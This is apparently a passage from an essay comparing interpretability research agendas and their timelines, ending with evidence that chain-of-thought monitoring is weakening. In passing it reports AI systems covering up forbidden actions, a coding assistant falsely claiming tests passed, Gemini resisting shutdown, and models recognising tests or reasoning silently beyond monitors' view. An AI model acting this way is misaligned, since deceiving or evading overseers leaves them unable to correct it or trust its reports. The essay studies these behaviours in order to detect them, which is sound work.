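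Bau wants interpretability to do more than catch deceptive models. He thinks its most important aim is to help people keep understanding the world, for example by teaching them things that only AI systems have learned. He also wants to know what thinking is. His disagreement with Google DeepMind is therefore partly about the purpose of interpretability, which no forecast could settle.

A simple example makes the dispute about Google DeepMind's two-week limit more precise. Suppose a researcher has 48 weeks, and one direction in ten is fruitful. A patient researcher gives two directions 24 weeks each and always recognises a fruitful one by the end. Their chance of finding at least one is 19%. An impatient researcher tries eight directions for two weeks each, which leaves 32 weeks to develop whatever looks promising. If half of all fruitful directions look promising within two weeks, the impatient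 researcher has a 34% chance of finding at least one. If only a fifth do, the chance is 15%, which is lower than the patient researcher's. The two strategies are equal when the share is about a quarter. This calculation ignores the time that false leads would waste. Ngo is in effect saying that the share is very low for the discoveries that matter most.

### Curiosity first, a test at the end

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic falls between these positions. According to Google DeepMind, the team picks an interesting question about a model and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands what is going on. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Another project began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers had no practical question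 until they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the assistant character. They then asked whether keeping activity along that direction high would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.

That project would have failed a strict two-week check. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final test but is wary of concentrating on them earlier. In the steering experiment, searching for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because the team wanted to measure the amount of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind attributes the team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover. It doubts that most researchers can relax the limits in the same way.

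Lindsey combines this freedom with a very short horizon. In December 2026, he announced that the team was moving away from seeking full understanding and now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training. His reasons for the change were mostly about present needs. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

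In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This was more aggressive than his bet that a reliable scan would exist within five to ten years. The team can pursue this goal without fully understanding the network, because a detector doesn't have to explain all of it. But showing that a detector is reliable requires knowing how often it misses problems, and the audits of 2026 mostly reported what the tools found. With at most a year left, Anthropic looks unlikely to reach the goal on time. Still, Amodei expected every advance to improve the odds, so he didn't treat the race as all or nothing.

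Some companies are still publicly optimistic about the larger aim. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that people can build understandable frontier AI systems before superintelligent models are in wide use.

In the theoretical programme behind its AlgZoo networks, ARC judges an explanation by whether it predicts a network's accuracy, so an explanation can succeed even if it is too complex for a person to hold in their head. This avoids much of the difficulty of defining "full understanding". It also gives some protection against dead salmon, because an explanation that only sounds right won't predict the accuracy correctly. But the work is far from any practical use, since ARC is still stuck on a network with 432 parameters. The programme makes most sense for someone who expects a long timeline, or who expects AI to do much of the research.

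### Which disagreements are about time?

The table compares four of these positions by premise. Where someone hasn't stated a view, it gives what their agenda seems to require.

| Premise | Google DeepMind's team | Gao | Ngo | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time left | Wants payoffs within ten years, with extra weight on AGI in two to five | Needs enough time to work up from small models to large ones | Rejects ten years as a limit on plans | Wants results now or within 18 months, plus some basic science |
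| Can people foresee breakthroughs? | Often enough, if they check their progress on tasks | Not reliably, but good measures can guide the search | Almost never, for the most important ones | Not at the start, but they can recognise a result and test it |
| Is partial understanding enough? | Yes, to reduce the risk substantially | For a while, until the methods break | Only with luck | Yes, for many current investigations |
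| Will the work transfer to future models? | Methods will transfer better than particular findings | More likely if people know why a method works | Fundamental principles should | The team can repeat the work on each new model |
| Does the agenda need AI to do much of the research? | No | Probably, if time is short | Probably, if time is short | No |

Suppose all four agreed that AGI would arrive in 2028 and that AI would do little interpretability research before then. Nobody expects a full account of a large model by 2028, so Gao's agenda would lose most of its practical appeal, and the arguments about transfer would matter much less. Ngo might still refuse to switch, because he doubts that the quicker work reliably helps.

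If they agreed on 2045 instead, they would still disagree about almost every row except the first. Google DeepMind would still ask for frequent tests, and Gao would still ask for explanations that survive a change of architecture. Agreement on a short timeline would settle more, because a short deadline rules out some agendas whatever their merits, whereas people who expect a long one can still disagree about how science works.

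Evidence could settle some of these other disagreements. Researchers could check how often fruitful lines of work showed promise early, or repeat an old analysis on a new model to see how much of it still holds. The disagreement about what the field as a whole should do is smaller than it looks. Google DeepMind wants some people to do basic science, and Gao's critic wants some to pursue the ambitious agenda, so they disagree mainly about how many people should work on each agenda.

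### One year of work under each agenda

A researcher in January 2027 might worry about a coding assistant that sometimes tells users its code has passed tests it never ran.

Under Google DeepMind's agenda, the researcher collects real cases and reads the assistant's written reasoning. If the assistant has confused two sets of tests, a clearer prompt may solve the problem within a month. If not, the researcher trains a probe on cases where they know whether the tests ran, then tries it on other programming languages and other models. They spend the autumn looking for false reports that the probe misses. By December they have a detector with a measured error rate and have abandoned several other ideas. The main danger is that the probe has learned to detect something that merely accompanies false reports, such as a long conversation, and will fail on next year's model.

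Under Gao's agenda, the researcher trains a small model on code because the assistant is far too large to start with. They study something simpler, such as how the small model keeps track of whether a function has run. They work out the easy circuits quickly and spend most of the year on stricter tests and on behaviour that is harder to explain. In December they can predict some of the small model's mistakes from its weights. The company that makes the assistant can't use this yet, and whether anyone ever will depends on others extending the method to larger models.

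On a team like Lindsey's, the researcher has access to the company's next model before release. They spend two months exploring what happens inside the model before it makes true and false reports, and find a direction that is active mainly before the false ones. They suppress that direction, count how many false reports remain, and give the result to the auditors in spring. When a new model arrives in the summer, they repeat the process. A researcher outside the company could hardly follow this plan without the same early access.

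A researcher persuaded by Ngo or Bau might ask what it would mean for a network to believe that a test had passed. They could compare how models represent statements they assert and statements they only repeat. After a year, they might have a much better question or nothing, and it may be hard to tell which. At ARC, the same researcher would spend the year trying to calculate a tiny network's accuracy. They would know exactly how well they had done, but their work would be the furthest from the coding assistant.

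If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, the detector and the audit will probably have been somewhat useful, and the other projects will matter mainly if AI researchers take them up. If it arrives in 2045, the detector itself will be long obsolete. Google DeepMind's team would accept this, because it thinks most research on today's models is valuable for showing which methods work. By then the small circuit or the better question might have led to something larger, though most projects like these don't.

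### What if models stop writing down their reasoning?

The easiest method available to pragmatic researchers, reading a model's chain of thought, is becoming less reliable. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and people or other AI systems can check it for signs of trouble. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 2 December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

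One of the institute's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take about six minutes.

The trend will probably continue. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps as their basic ability to predict text improves. Some changes in architecture have the same effect, and further training can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor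 through their written reasoning.

An innocent-looking chain of thought is now weaker evidence than it was, although solving a maths problem silently isn't the same as hiding a plan, and many long tasks may still require written steps. When Google DeepMind's team studied Gemini's resistance to shutdown, it found the explanation by reading the model's reasoning, then confirmed it by changing the prompt. If a model could do much more of its thinking silently, the text might leave out whatever decided the action, and the researchers would have to rely more on the experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, anticipated this in an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, calling readable reasoning very convenient but also very fragile.

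Internal methods also become harder to check, because researchers often compare their results with what a model writes. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, the model stopped commenting on being in a test, which was one sign that a steering vector was working. If future models recognise tests without mentioning it, this check will be much less useful. Tools that turn internal activity into words might replace some of the missing text but, as Yogesh worries, those words may be wrong.

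The finding is consistent with the pragmatic agenda but changes it. Google DeepMind's rule is to use complicated methods only when simple ones fail, and a simple one is starting to fail. In 2025 the team thought it was too early to study models that reason in internal activity instead of words, because nobody knew what such models would look like. Researchers can now study long silent reasoning in ordinary models, so it is a reasonable proxy task. Lindsey's team already cites this as a reason for its new priorities and is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

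Gao can fairly claim to have predicted this kind of failure. But the failure of one partial method doesn't show that only full understanding can replace it, since a good probe might be enough for some purposes. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Interpretability may therefore have to be ready before transformative AI arrives, by the time models can do most of their dangerous thinking without writing any of it down.
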